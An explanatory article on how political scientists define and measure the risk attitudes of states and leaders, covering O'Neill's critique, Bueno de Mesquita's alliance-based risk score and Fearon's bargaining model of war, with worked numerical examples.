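# Risk attitudes of states and leaders in war and crisis decisions

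## What does it mean to call a state or a leader risk-averse?

A risk attitude is a decision-maker's disposition towards gambles. Some people prefer a sure outcome to an uncertain one that is worth the same on average, some prefer the uncertain one, and some are indifferent. Economists use the idea to explain insurance and investment. Political scientists borrowed it to explain why governments sometimes start wars, or take steps that could lead to war, when a safer course is open.

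The idea is attractive partly because it allows for differences in temperament between rational leaders. Barry O'Neill remarks in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998) that one can call the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev risk-acceptant and his successor Leonid Brezhnev risk-averse without implying that either was less rational than the other. But the terms have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where "risk-averse" just means cautious.

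### What a gamble is worth

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Its expected value is the average outcome, found by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected value of 50.

People do not choose by expected value alone. *Lecture Note 16* (Autor, 2016) describes a coin flip that pays $10 million on heads and costs $9.8 million on tails. The flip is worth $100,000 to the player on average, but hardly anyone would want to play.

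Expected utility theory replaces the amounts with numbers for how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount. Then 100 has a utility of 10, 0 has a utility of 0, and an even chance of the two has an expected utility of 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so 25 is the certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that this person finds as good as the gamble. The gamble's average is 50, which is 25 more than the certainty equivalent. This difference is the risk premium, the amount the person would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty.

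This is because the square-root utility curve flattens as the amount grows. The first 25 brings 5 units of utility, and it takes another 75 to bring the next 5. Such a curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it runs below the curve. A convex curve gets steeper and describes someone who likes gambles. Autor compares the square root with two other utility functions, with the following results for an even chance of 100 or 0.

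| Utility of an amount | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its square root (concave) | 5 | 25 | 25 | Risk-averse |
| The amount itself (straight line) | 50 | 50 | 0 | Risk-neutral |
| Its square (convex) | 5,000 | 70.7 | −20.7 | Risk-acceptant |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* defines a person as risk-averse if the certainty equivalent of any gamble is no more than its expected value. This is true exactly when the person's utility curve is concave. The usual measure of how strongly the curve bends is −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the curve at the amount x and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes.

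None of this requires money. In Autor's account of the theory, people whose preferences over gambles meet certain consistency conditions behave as if they were maximizing expected utility, and their utilities can be inferred from their choices. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome, rather than the worst, at which a person would be indifferent between gambling and accepting the outcome in between. For example, a leader who would fight only if the chance of victory were at least 70 percent gives the present peace a utility of 0.7, where defeat is 0 and victory is 1.

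An old complaint about the standard theory is that it uses a single utility curve to represent two different things. One is that a second million matters less to most people than the first, even when nothing is uncertain. The other is unease about uncertainty itself. In the standard theory, "risk-averse" covers both. The French economist Maurice Allais held in 1953 that a proper account needs a separate measure of each, and the "rank-dependent" theories that began in 1982 do separate them, as Quiggin explains in *Expected utility* (2002).

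### Four reasons for the same war

Suppose a government in a dispute over a province can either accept a guaranteed share or fight for the whole. Fighting brings all of the province (100) or none of it (0), the true odds are even, and, for simplicity, the war causes no other losses. If the government fights, we can infer nothing about its attitude to risk from that choice alone, because at least four quite different governments would do the same.

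The government may like gambles. If its utility is the square of its payoff, it values the war as much as a certain payoff of 70.7. It therefore rejects its rival's offer of 60, even though 60 is more than the war is worth on average.

A government that chooses war may instead have a poor status quo. A government with square-root utility is risk-averse by definition, but if its share of the province is worth only 20, it still fights, because it values the war as much as getting 25 for certain.

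Optimism produces the same result. Suppose the risk-averse government is offered 60 but believes that its chance of winning is 80 percent. The war now has an expected utility of 8, which makes it as good as a sure 64 and better than the offer. The government is as risk-averse as before but is wrong about the odds. Expected utility theory separates attitudes to risk from beliefs about the odds by using one function for utilities and another for probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains. A few writers do call people risk-seeking when they underrate the chance of a loss. O'Neill thinks this usage is rare because "aversion" suggests avoiding risk on purpose, and people don't misjudge probabilities on purpose.

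Finally, a leader may have private reasons to fight. Suppose he will lose office if he accepts the 60, and will keep it only if he wins. He is then choosing between an even chance of political survival and no chance. He will fight whatever the shape of his utility curve, even if the settlement would be much better for the country.

O'Neill complains that scholars have often skipped this step and inferred decision-makers' attitudes to risk directly from their actions. They have called Britain and France risk-acceptant for intervening in the Suez crisis of 1956, and President Eisenhower cautious for staying out. But within the theory, every decision-maker chooses the option with the higher expected utility, and for a risk-averse one that may well be the uncertain option. In an exam question O'Neill uses, a risk-averse person must choose between a sure outcome with a utility of 100 and an even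 gamble with an expected utility of 100. Students reliably pick the sure outcome, but the person would be indifferent, because the utilities already include the dislike of risk.

He also suspects that hindsight influences which decisions scholars call risky. The ones they pick out mostly turned out badly, so a reader is likely to find a study of Kennedy's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs but unlikely to find one of his blockade of Cuba during the missile crisis. Foreign policy also rarely offers a choice without risk, since leaving things as they are can go wrong too, according to adambrown.info's summary of a 1997 article by the political scientist Jack Levy.

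### O'Neill's objection: no equal units

O'Neill's main objection is that "risk-averse" may have no meaning even if an investigator knows both the odds as the leader saw them and the leader's exact utilities.

Concavity means that equal steps towards the goal add less and less utility. It therefore requires an interval scale, which is a measure with meaningful equal steps. Money qualifies because going from $2 to $3 adds one dollar, just as going from $5 to $6 does. Unemployment also qualifies, because a rise from 4 to 7 percent puts as many additional people out of work as a rise from 10 to 13 percent. Deaths and territory qualify too. IQ scores do not, since nobody can say in what sense the step from 60 to 70 equals the step from 130 to 140. The typical goal in foreign policy is a bundle of things without an interval scale.

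The leader who would fight only with at least a 70 percent chance of victory is risk-averse if peace lies halfway between defeat and victory, because a risk-neutral leader would then fight at anything above 50 percent. If peace lies nine-tenths of the way from defeat to victory, the same leader is risk-acceptant. Other critics had treated locating peace on this scale as a problem of getting good data on what leaders think. O'Neill makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about where peace lies, so better data could not settle the question.

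Some theorists have simply assumed a scale for measuring outcomes. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's original expected utility theory of war spaced defeat, the status quo and victory at equal intervals. On that spacing, a leader who values the status quo at 0.6, where defeat is 0 and victory is 1, is risk-averse because 0.6 is more than one half. O'Neill tests this assumption by splitting "losing" into losing badly, losing, and losing indecisively. If the five outcomes are equally spaced, the status quo sits two-thirds of the way from losing to winning, so the same leader counts as risk-acceptant even though only the number of categories for defeat has changed.

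Even a good scale for measuring outcomes does not settle whether someone is risk-averse, because there may be two such scales. O'Neill imagines an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years at a fixed annual interest rate that she does not yet know. Her utility is the rate raised to the power 3/2, which is a convex function. If the rate is equally likely to be 8 or 16 percent, the average is 12 percent, but she finds the gamble as good as a sure 12.33 percent. She is therefore risk-acceptant on the interest-rate scale.

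Now count in dollars. After ten years 8 percent has produced $21,589 and 16 percent has produced $44,114, an average of $32,852. The sure 12.33 percent would have produced $31,996. She regards a sure sum as equal to the gamble although it is $856 below the gamble's average, so she is risk-averse. It is the same woman making the same decision. (The reversal needs rates above about 5.9 percent, a condition that O'Neill leaves out. Below that, his formula is convex in dollars too.)

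One could object that she really wants the dollars. O'Neill answers that she wants them for a vacation, and that the number of days they buy may not rise linearly with the money, so the verdict could change again. A risk attitude in this sense describes a person's choices relative to a scale that somebody has to choose.

### Two repairs

One of O'Neill's solutions is to compare decision-makers with each other instead of with a neutral baseline. He matches the outcomes of two parties in some sensible way, victory with victory and defeat with defeat, and plots the second party's utilities against the first's. If the points form a rising concave curve, the second party is more risk-averse. Economists already compare people this way over money. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, one person is more risk-averse than another if their utility is a concave function of the other's or, equivalently, if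 their certainty equivalent is no higher for any gamble. O'Neill's contribution is to recognize that the comparison still works when outcomes aren't measured in money.

In practice, the more risk-averse side is the one that demands better odds before fighting. A leader who wants a 70 percent chance of victory is more risk-averse than one who wants 40 percent. The same method can compare a leader with himself a year earlier.

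O'Neill wants his definition to identify a stable trait in people. He cites studies of business executives and work by psychologists who asked students what chance of success a person should require before giving up medicine for music. People were consistent, but only within one type of danger, so someone bold with money may be timid about physical harm. These findings are decent evidence for a trait but weak evidence about war, because war involves several types of danger at once.

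A leader who demands a 70 percent chance of winning may dislike gambling, or may just have a very comfortable peace to lose. The relative definition cannot separate these two explanations, which were among the four that needed separating. It works only if the matched outcomes are really alike for both sides.

The other repair keeps an absolute baseline and gets it by counting goods, with no need to measure them. Imagine an even chance of winning both a sports car and a speedboat or else neither, and compare it with an even chance of winning only the car or only the boat. Each gamble gives a 50 percent chance of the car and a 50 percent chance of the boat, so it makes no difference which of the two a person likes better. What remains is whether he or she would rather go for everything or be sure of something. Someone who wants to be sure of something is risk-averse:

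u(neither) + u(both) < u(car) + u(boat)

This property is called submodularity in mathematics, and it means that a second good thing is worth less to someone who already has the first. Suppose a government wants a border province and a trade treaty. It is risk-averse in this sense if it prefers a plan that is certain to bring exactly one of them, with a coin toss deciding which, to a plan with an even chance of bringing both or neither.

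O'Neill's definition has consequences that theorists might not expect. In their theory of foreign policy, Clifton Morgan and Glenn Palmer divided a state's goals into two goods, its security and its other aims, and calculated utility by multiplying a power of one by a power of the other. Under O'Neill's definition, that formula makes every government risk-acceptant at all times. Combined with the psychologist Duncan Luce's work on how people value things they receive together, the definition also implies that people are risk-averse about gains and risk-acceptant about losses, which is the central claim of prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk.

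The test does not work for goods that complement each other. Anyone offered a left shoe and a right shoe will want both or neither, whatever their attitude to risk, and the same may be true of a province and its only port. An analyst also has to know the utilities first, so this definition does not justify inferring a risk attitude from a war. O'Neill himself describes the experimental research as small so far.

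If he is right, expected utility still works as an account of choice, because it does not require a scale for measuring outcomes. Claims about risk aversion over territory, money or lives are still meaningful if the writer names the scale and uses it consistently, as are claims that one leader would accept worse odds than another. But a writer could not call a leader risk-acceptant without qualification and cite a war he chose as proof. Allais's separate measure of value could in principle supply the missing scale, if anyone found a way to determine it for a head of government.

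### Whose attitude?

All of these definitions describe a single decision-maker, but a state usually has several. The summary of Levy's article at adambrown.info raises this objection to prospect theory, arguing that psychologists developed and tested its ideas on individuals, and that what is rational for a state's members may not be rational for the state as a whole.

A state's attitude to risk can differ from those of its leaders because it also depends on how they make decisions together. In a hypothetical cabinet, three ministers agree about the facts and differ only in the chance of victory they would need before voting for war: 30, 50 and 80 percent. If the majority decides, the state goes to war once the chance of victory reaches 50 percent. If every minister has a veto, the threshold is 80 percent. If the boldest minister commands the army and can start the war alone, it is 30 percent.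 An observer who compared these states by the odds they accept would find three different attitudes to risk, although the ministers are the same. With three or more options, majority voting can also produce a cycle in which negotiation beats blockade, blockade beats invasion and invasion beats negotiation, and no utility function can represent such preferences.

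## Can a state's appetite for risk be read from its alliances?

In *The War Trap* (1981), the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita avoided the problem of divided cabinets by assuming that a single strong leader decides on war. He then tried to calculate, from public records alone, what such a leader stood to gain by fighting. In 1985 he added a measure of how much risk each state was willing to take. Both calculations rely heavily on lists of alliances going back to 1816, so the method can cover many governments whose private deliberations are unavailable to researchers.

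### The expected utility of a war

The calculation starts by giving each state a number between 0 and 1 for its share of the world's power, according to Entropic Thoughts' *War*, a blogger's account of the book. The usual index averages a state's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reports that the United States reached 0.384 in 1945, the highest score of any state so far. Bueno de Mesquita reduced a state's power with distance, because armies are harder to use far from home. The attacker's chance of winning then depends on the two sides' power, including any help they can expect from other states.

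The value of winning a war is harder to measure, because nobody can look up how much one government would value control over another's foreign policy. Bueno de Mesquita reasoned that states mostly ally with states they agree with, so two governments with similar sets of alliances probably want similar things. He measured the similarity with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. He also assumed that the winner of a war imposes its whole foreign policy on the loser. Few wars end that way, but the assumption lets him set both the gain from victory and the loss from defeat equal to the gap between the two states' policies.

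The expected utility of attacking is then

E(U) = P × (utility of winning) + (1 − P) × (utility of losing)

where P is the chance of winning. Suppose two states' alliances have a similarity of 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Victory is worth 0.8 and defeat −0.8. An attacker with a 70 percent chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.32, and one with a 40 percent chance has −0.16.

In this simplified case, alliances determine how much is at stake but do not affect whether the war has a positive expected value. The possible gain equals the possible loss, so the expected value is positive whenever the attacker is more likely to win than to lose. In the full model, only the likely behavior of third parties and the changes a leader expects in the enemy's policy can alter that.

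Bueno de Mesquita held that a positive expected utility is necessary for starting a war, but not sufficient. A leader who expects to gain by fighting may still do nothing, or may get what he wants with a threat. According to Entropic Thoughts, war has a negative expected utility for 68 percent of randomly chosen pairs of countries, which would help explain why most countries are at peace with most others.

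Less obviously, the theory implies that a formal alliance does not by itself bring anyone into a war, since a third state joins only if it has something of its own to gain. It also implies that close friends may be more likely to fight than bitter enemies. Friends have more room to grow apart than states that already disagree about everything, and the stronger friend may use force to prevent it. Entropic Thoughts cites the American and Soviet interventions in allied countries during the Cold War, and reports that wars between allies have been more common than wars between apparent foes. That is weaker support than it seems, because allies are often neighbors, and neighbors fight more often anyway.

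The book's main test covered conflicts between 1816 and 1974. According to figures quoted from it by the blog Entropic Thoughts, expected utility was positive for 76 percent of the states that started the fighting and 14 percent of those that did not. The difference is large for such crude data. But positive expected utility was supposed to be necessary for starting a conflict, and about a quarter of initiators lacked it, so either the measurements were often wrong or the condition is not necessary.

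### Does the test fit the theory?

In *War and Expected-Utility Theory* (1984), Harrison Wagner argued that the theory in Bueno de Mesquita's book cannot be derived from his assumptions, and that the version actually tested makes more sense as a form of a different theory, one Bueno de Mesquita claimed to have discredited. A test could go wrong in this way because, if gains and losses are equal, "states attack when their expected utility is positive" reduces to "states attack when they are stronger", which a person could believe without believing anything about utility.

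Wagner also noticed ten cases in which the book gives an expected utility of .000 or −.000, which he took to be tiny numbers that had been rounded. A test based only on whether the number is above or below zero gives these cases the same weight as any others.

*The War Trap Revisited* (Bueno de Mesquita 1985) revised the model to correct what he called several deficiencies. He removed most of its zero-sum character and its tendency to compare utilities between people. Using annual data on capabilities, he reported that several of the earlier results still held. He also built attitudes to risk into the utility function by letting it curve.

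### From alliances to a risk score

The idea behind the risk score is that some alliances leave a state safer than others. For any set of alliances, one can add up the expected utility that all other states would get from attacking. The higher the total, the greater the danger. An analyst then works out the same total for the other portfolios of alliances that the state could have had. One of these would have been the safest and another the most exposed, and the score records where the actual portfolio lies between them:

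R = (2 × actual danger − highest − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

R is −1 for a state that has made itself as safe as it could, 0 for one halfway between, and 1 for one that is as exposed as possible. A second formula turns this into an exponent:

r = (1 − R/3) / (1 + R/3)

Dividing by 3 keeps the exponent r between ½ and 2. The utility of an outcome is 1 − dʳ, where d is how far the outcome falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state is risk-averse if r is above 1 and risk-acceptant if it is below 1.

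The last column of the table shows the lowest chance of victory at which a state would give up a peace halfway between defeat and victory. The figures are for a state whose danger would be 2 with the safest possible alliances and 10 with the most exposed.

| Actual danger | R | r | Chance of victory it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 62% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 39% |
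| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |

A state's choice of alliances strongly affects the wars the model predicts it will start. When the exponent is 1, the curve is a straight line and the new model reduces to the original.

James Morrow, who developed the measure further in 1987, treated a government's choice of alliances as a trade between security and autonomy. Allies offer protection but expect something in return, so a government that avoids commitments keeps more freedom to pursue its own aims. This gives a reason to read exposure as a willingness to take risks, since the exposed state accepts danger to get something it wants. But the measure can mislead, because a government that cares intensely about its independence will do without allies even if it dislikes risk.

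O'Neill adds that a state may be close to its safest position by luck. If the policies a government prefers for other reasons happen to offend nobody powerful, it will score as risk-averse without having given up anything for safety. His separate complaint about interval scales also applies here, since "halfway between defeat and victory" means halfway in alliance similarity.

Another difficulty is that the model uses alliances to measure both what states want and how willing they are to gamble for it. If alliances are a poor guide to interests, the error carries over into the risk score, which is calculated from other states' expected utilities. A model could therefore predict wars well because it measures power accurately, even if its risk scores are wrong.

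### Wider tests

The best-known study of risk and the great powers did not test this score, though it is easily mistaken for a test of it. In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) examined pairs of rival great powers from 1816 to 1975 to learn what made one side start a militarized dispute, meaning a recorded threat, display or use of force. They found that the effect of uncertainty in the international system depended on decision-makers' risk propensity. Arms races, shifts in power and the rival's past behavior also mattered, while nuclear weapons had no systematic effect.

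However, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1995) state in the description of their deposited data, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975*, that they measured risk attitudes from the findings of prospect theory. Their study therefore seems to give no direct support to the alliance score. O'Neill doubts that the study concerns risk aversion at all. In his reading, a state counts as risk-averse in their model if it avoids choices whose probabilities are unclear. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and several experiments have found no correlation between it and risk aversion.

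Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman turned the theory into a game in *War and Reason* (1992). Two states decide in turn whether to make demands, give in, negotiate or use force, and their expected utilities determine which outcome the model predicts. The original test used 707 dyad-years (one dyad-year is one pair of states in one year), all from Europe between 1816 and 1970. *A Cross-Validation of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's International Interaction Game* (Bennett and Stam, 2000) applied the same methods to the whole international system from 1816 to 1984, using EUGene, a program that computes alliance similarities, risk scores and expected utilities for every state and year. According to Penn State's *Collaborative Research on the Expected Utility Theory of War*, the largest analyses covered nearly 700,000 directed dyad-years, which count each state's conduct towards the other separately.

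The theory did reasonably well among "politically relevant" pairs, usually defined as neighbors and pairs that include a major power. In the companion article, *A universal test of an expected utility theory of war* (2000), the predictions still correlated with behavior after control variables were added. Among all pairs of states, the relationship was less clear and the effects of key variables were smaller. Some weakening is natural because most distant pairs of small states have neither a reason nor the means to fight, but the theory's formulas already include power and distance, so they should identify those pairs without a separate filter.

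The differences between regions are more damaging to the model. In their later book, *The Behavioral Origins of War*, Bennett and Stam found that it fits Europe reasonably well and the Middle East and Asia somewhat less well. In the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, conflict was less frequent when the model predicted war than when it did not. They concluded that the game assumes Western preferences. A political scientist writing on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, objected that one can infer different preferences from a failed prediction only if the game correctly describes the situation leaders faced, and he thinks it did not. The Americas and sub-Saharan Africa have had fewer than half as many wars between states as Europe but a roughly similar number of civil wars, and the model leaves out the threat of rebellion at home.

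The alliance data may also be part of the problem. From the late 1940s, most states in the Americas belonged to a single defense pact, the Rio Treaty. El Salvador and Honduras were both members when they went to war in 1969. A measure that infers interests from alliances would have shown very little conflict between their interests.

All these tests apply to the model as a whole, and the risk score is only one part of it. Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, examined the score itself for countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. They found that democracies were more risk-averse, whatever the strategic context, and that states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than stable ones. The democracies' apparent caution could reflect temperament, or it could reflect the protection of NATO. Many of Europe's democracies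 were members for more than 40 of those years, which made them dangerous to attack, and that safety would register as caution in the score.

### What alliances actually measure

Bueno de Mesquita measured similarity with Kendall's tau-b, a correlation between rankings. Researchers give each alliance a number, usually 3 for a promise of defense, 2 for neutrality or non-aggression, 1 for a promise to consult and 0 for no alliance. Each state also gets a 3 for its commitment to itself. Researchers then calculate tau-b by checking, for every pair of countries, whether two governments rank the pair in the same order.

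Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999) that tau-b compares how two governments rank other countries, and governments with the same ranking can make very different commitments. Suppose one promises to defend three neighbors and another promises only to consult the same three. Tau-b does not capture the difference, because both rank those neighbors above everyone else. Signorino and Ritter proposed an alternative called S, which adds up the differences between the two sets of commitments and rescales the total so that 1 means identical and −1 means as different as possible.

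Signorino and Ritter's example was Germany and Russia in 1914, the year they went to war. Their list has 20 European states, which make 190 pairs. Germany and Russia rank 13 of these pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders, and the rest are ties. Each of the 13 pairs ranked in the same order consists of Italy and one of the 13 countries allied with neither Germany nor Russia. Italy had a defense pact with Germany and a looser relationship with Russia. Different measures give quite different results for the same list.

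| Measure | Similarity of Germany and Russia, 1914 |
|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.03 |
| S, all states equal | 0.40 |
| S, weighted by each state's power | −0.46 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.06 |

The unweighted S is high because two governments count as agreeing about Norway and Albania when neither has an alliance with them. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, pointed out that S doesn't account for how rare alliances are, or for how much states differ in their readiness to form them. He recommends Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Germany and Russia agree on 14 of the 20 states if we count only whether a tie of any kind exists, but we would expect them to agree on 13.6 by chance.

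Weighting by power gives the most believable result for 1914 but creates problems in other cases. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* notes that the weighted similarity of Israel and Jordan in 1950 depends much more on their agreement about India than on their agreement about Egypt.

Bennett and Matthew Rupert's *Comparing measures of political similarity* (2003) found that tau-b and S correlate but are not interchangeable. In the paper's reanalysis, the expected utility theory predicted actual conflict better with S than with tau-b, so some of the theory's errors evidently came from the measure. The result also raises doubts about risk scores calculated with tau-b, because changing the measure of similarity changes the danger attached to every alliance portfolio.

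No formula can infer a state's appetite for risk from its alliances if those alliances do not reflect shared interests. In one large data set, only about 35 percent of alliances include a promise of defense, while 56 percent include a promise not to attack each other. *Some Comments* observes that governments often sign such non-aggression pacts because they distrust each other. Eight of the 12 alliances that Russia had in force at some point between 1850 and 1899 were with Austria-Hungary, Prussia or Germany, neighbors with which its relations were often strained. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* explains other alliances as diversification, in which a state spreads its commitments in case one ally proves unreliable. A state may therefore have many allies because it is cautious or because its allies are unreliable.

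Bueno de Mesquita's method partly addresses the worry about geography and threat. It compares a state with itself under different alliances, so a neighbor that would be equally dangerous under all of them does not affect the score. But this works only if the state could have chosen the other alliances. Soviet troops stopped Hungary from leaving the Warsaw Pact in 1956, so we can learn little from its later alliances about how its leaders felt about risk.

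Alliances also tend to outlast the people who sign them. The Franco-Russian alliance of 1893 lasted until November 1917, through a change of tsar and many French governments. A risk score based on alliances would distinguish Khrushchev from Brezhnev only if the Soviet Union's alliances, or the powers around it, had changed in the right direction at the right time. Such a score may indicate something about a state's exposure over decades, but it is poorly suited to explaining why one leader took a risk that another would have refused.

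### What became of the measure

Researchers still study how to measure similarity, but those who study war seem to have largely stopped using the risk score since Weitsman and Shambaugh used it. *Concept and measurement*, a 2024 article, evaluates S and tau-b and proposes alternatives, and current software for the statistical study of war supplies several similarity measures, with kappa as the preferred choice. Bennett (2011) defended EUGene mainly as a tool for building data sets. Risk appears again in Bueno de Mesquita's later computer model for forecasting group decisions, which Scholz, Calbert and Smith set out to reconstruct in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*.

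## How much does risk aversion widen the room for a settlement?

Bueno de Mesquita asked whether a government could expect to gain by attacking. The political scientist James Fearon thought this question left out the possibility of a deal. War kills people and destroys property whoever wins, so both governments would do better to settle on terms that reflect the likely result. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asked what could stop two rational governments from reaching such a settlement. Attitudes to risk are part of the answer, because a settlement is certain and a war is a gamble.

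### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something that they can divide in any proportion, such as territory. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. Each side's utility is 1 for having everything and 0 for having nothing. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also lowers A's utility by c_A and B's by c_B. These losses are measured relative to the stakes, so even a mild war makes them large if there is little to win.

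A's expected utility from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. B's is 1 − p − c_B. Both sides prefer a settlement to war if

u_A(x) > p − c_A  and  u_B(1 − x) > 1 − p − c_B

For risk-neutral states, the utility of a share is the share itself, and the two conditions reduce to

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width, c_A + c_B, is the total cost of the war.

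Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A risk-averse state's utility curve is concave, so the state values a certain share p of the prize more than a probability p of winning all of it. If A's share equals its chance of winning, both sides are therefore better off than if they fought. For two risk-averse states, this would be true even if war cost nothing.

Suppose the odds are even and war lowers each side's utility by 0.1. War then has an expected utility of 0.4 for each side, so neither will accept a settlement worth less. With square-root utility, each side will accept 16 percent of the territory, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. With squared utility, each side will insist on 63 percent.

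| Both sides' utility for a share | Least that each will accept | Range for A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Its square root (risk-averse) | 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| The share itself (risk-neutral) | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Its square (risk-acceptant) | 0.63 | None |

The range of settlements that both sides would accept is more than three times as wide for the risk-averse pair as for the risk-neutral pair. Most of that width comes from the risk-averse pair's dislike of the gamble, since their range would still run from 0.25 to 0.75 if fighting itself didn't lower their utility. The comparison assumes that war lowers everyone's utility by 0.1, although in practice the same number of deaths could affect two leaders differently.

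### Leaders who like gambling

If each side's utility is its share raised to the power a, each insists on at least 0.4^(1/a). The range disappears when that minimum exceeds one half, which requires a to be greater than ln 0.4 / ln 0.5, or about 1.32. A leader with this exponent would want 59 percent of the territory for certain before giving up a coin toss for all of it, even without the costs of war. Two less risk-seeking leaders can still find a division that both prefer to war. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a mathematics lecture from Florida State University, gives a similar example in which one side has a 40 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2. In that example, the range still exists with an exponent of 1.5 but not with an exponent of 2.

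The limit depends heavily on the cost of war. If the odds are even and war costs each side 0.01, an exponent of 1.03 is enough to eliminate the range of settlements. If war costs each side 0.25, the range disappears only when the exponent reaches 2. A slight liking for risk therefore matters most when leaders expect war to cost little.

Even two risk-seeking sides could toss a coin for the territory instead of fighting. The toss is the same gamble as the war without the costs, so it gives each side an expected utility of 0.5 instead of 0.4, whatever the shape of their utility curves. Fearon mentions lotteries as a way to settle disputes over things that are hard to divide, and notes that Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of the toss can still go to war, which is better than getting nothing. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory by Baliga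 and Sjöström (2024), credits this objection to the political scientist Robert Powell. So risk-seeking leads to war in this model only if something else, such as the inability to make a binding promise, also rules out the coin toss.

Fearon assumes that leaders are risk-averse or risk-neutral. He thinks exceptions are rare and names only Hitler as a possible one. Leaders normally want to keep their territory and their power. He compares a risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler, because such a leader would accept a series of bets that can be expected to destroy the state and the regime.

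The comparison is persuasive when applied to a leader who likes gambles at every level of success and keeps staking everything. A ruler who bet the whole state on ten wars, each at even odds, would have less than one chance in a thousand of surviving them all. But most wars put much less at stake, and a leader who likes just one gamble can start a war. The argument also has little bearing on leaders who are cautious when secure and reckless when they are about to lose office.

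Evidence about individuals gives some reason to doubt that a taste for risk is rare. *Who takes risks?* (1997), a study of foreign policy decision-making, found that some people were especially willing to take risks to make gains, but such people may not often come to run governments. Weitsman and Shambaugh's finding about new democracies cannot show whether a taste for risk is rare among states, because it only compares new democracies with more stable regimes.

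Fearon's conclusion depends on the two sides' combined liking for risk being too weak to outweigh the harm war would do them, not on risk-seeking leaders being rare. That condition is much easier to meet when the war would be terrible.

O'Neill accepts Fearon's use of territory but asks what the result means for disputes over goals that have no interval scale. The range of settlements can be defined without such a scale. Suppose we list the possible settlements in order, from best for A to best for B. Each government prefers some of them to war, and the range consists of the settlements both prefer to war. Measuring the land by population instead of area could change which government we call risk-averse, but it wouldn't change the range.

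### When only one side is risk-averse

If A is risk-neutral and B has square-root utility, with the same odds and costs as before, the settlements both sides would accept give A a share between 0.40 and 0.84. A still insists on at least 40 percent, but B will accept as little as 16 percent, compared with 40 percent if it were risk-neutral. The added settlements are all worse for B than any it would accept if it were risk-neutral.

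How much B loses from its risk aversion depends on how the two sides bargain. If A can make a final demand and knows B's preferences, it will take 84 percent of the territory. If B can make the final demand, A gets 40 percent and B loses nothing by being risk-averse. A standard compromise, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Two risk-neutral states would split the territory equally under this rule, but because B is risk-averse, A gets 64 percent and B gets 36.

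One state's risk aversion can make a settlement possible even when the other state is risk-seeking. If A has squared utility and B is risk-neutral, they cannot settle, because A wants at least 63 percent of the territory and B will give up at most 60. If B instead has square-root utility, both will accept any share for A between 63 and 84 percent, which leaves B with at most 37 percent.

B therefore has a reason to seem bolder than it is.

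### Why a wide range can still end in war

If A knows the most B will concede, A demands that much and B gives in. In Fearon's explanation of war, only B knows how heavy its losses from fighting would be, so A has to choose between a modest demand that B will certainly accept and a larger one that might start a war.

Let the odds be even and A's cost 0.1, as before, but suppose that B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. If both sides are risk-neutral, A can demand half the territory with no risk of war. If it demands 0.70, B will fight whenever its cost is below 0.20, which is 40 percent of the time. A's expected utility is then 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.58, the most it can get from any demand. A's best demand therefore carries a 40 percent risk of war, even though B would have accepted an even split whatever its cost.

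Changing either side's attitude to risk changes A's best demand.

| A's attitude | B's attitude | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.70 | 40% |
| Risk-averse (square root) | Risk-neutral | 0.53 | 5% |
| Risk-neutral | Risk-averse (square root) | 0.80 | 11% |
| Risk-averse (square root) | Risk-averse (square root) | 0.75 | 0% |
| Risk-acceptant (square) | Risk-neutral | 0.83 | 66% |

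If A is risk-averse, it demands little more than it can get safely. If B is risk-averse instead, A demands more than it would from a risk-neutral B, yet war is much less likely. This is because A could get 75 percent safely and has little reason to risk such a good settlement for slightly more.

When A likes gambling, war breaks out in about 66 cases out of 100. In 26 of those, B's cost of fighting is so low that no division would satisfy both sides. In the other 40, an acceptable division exists, but A asks for too much.

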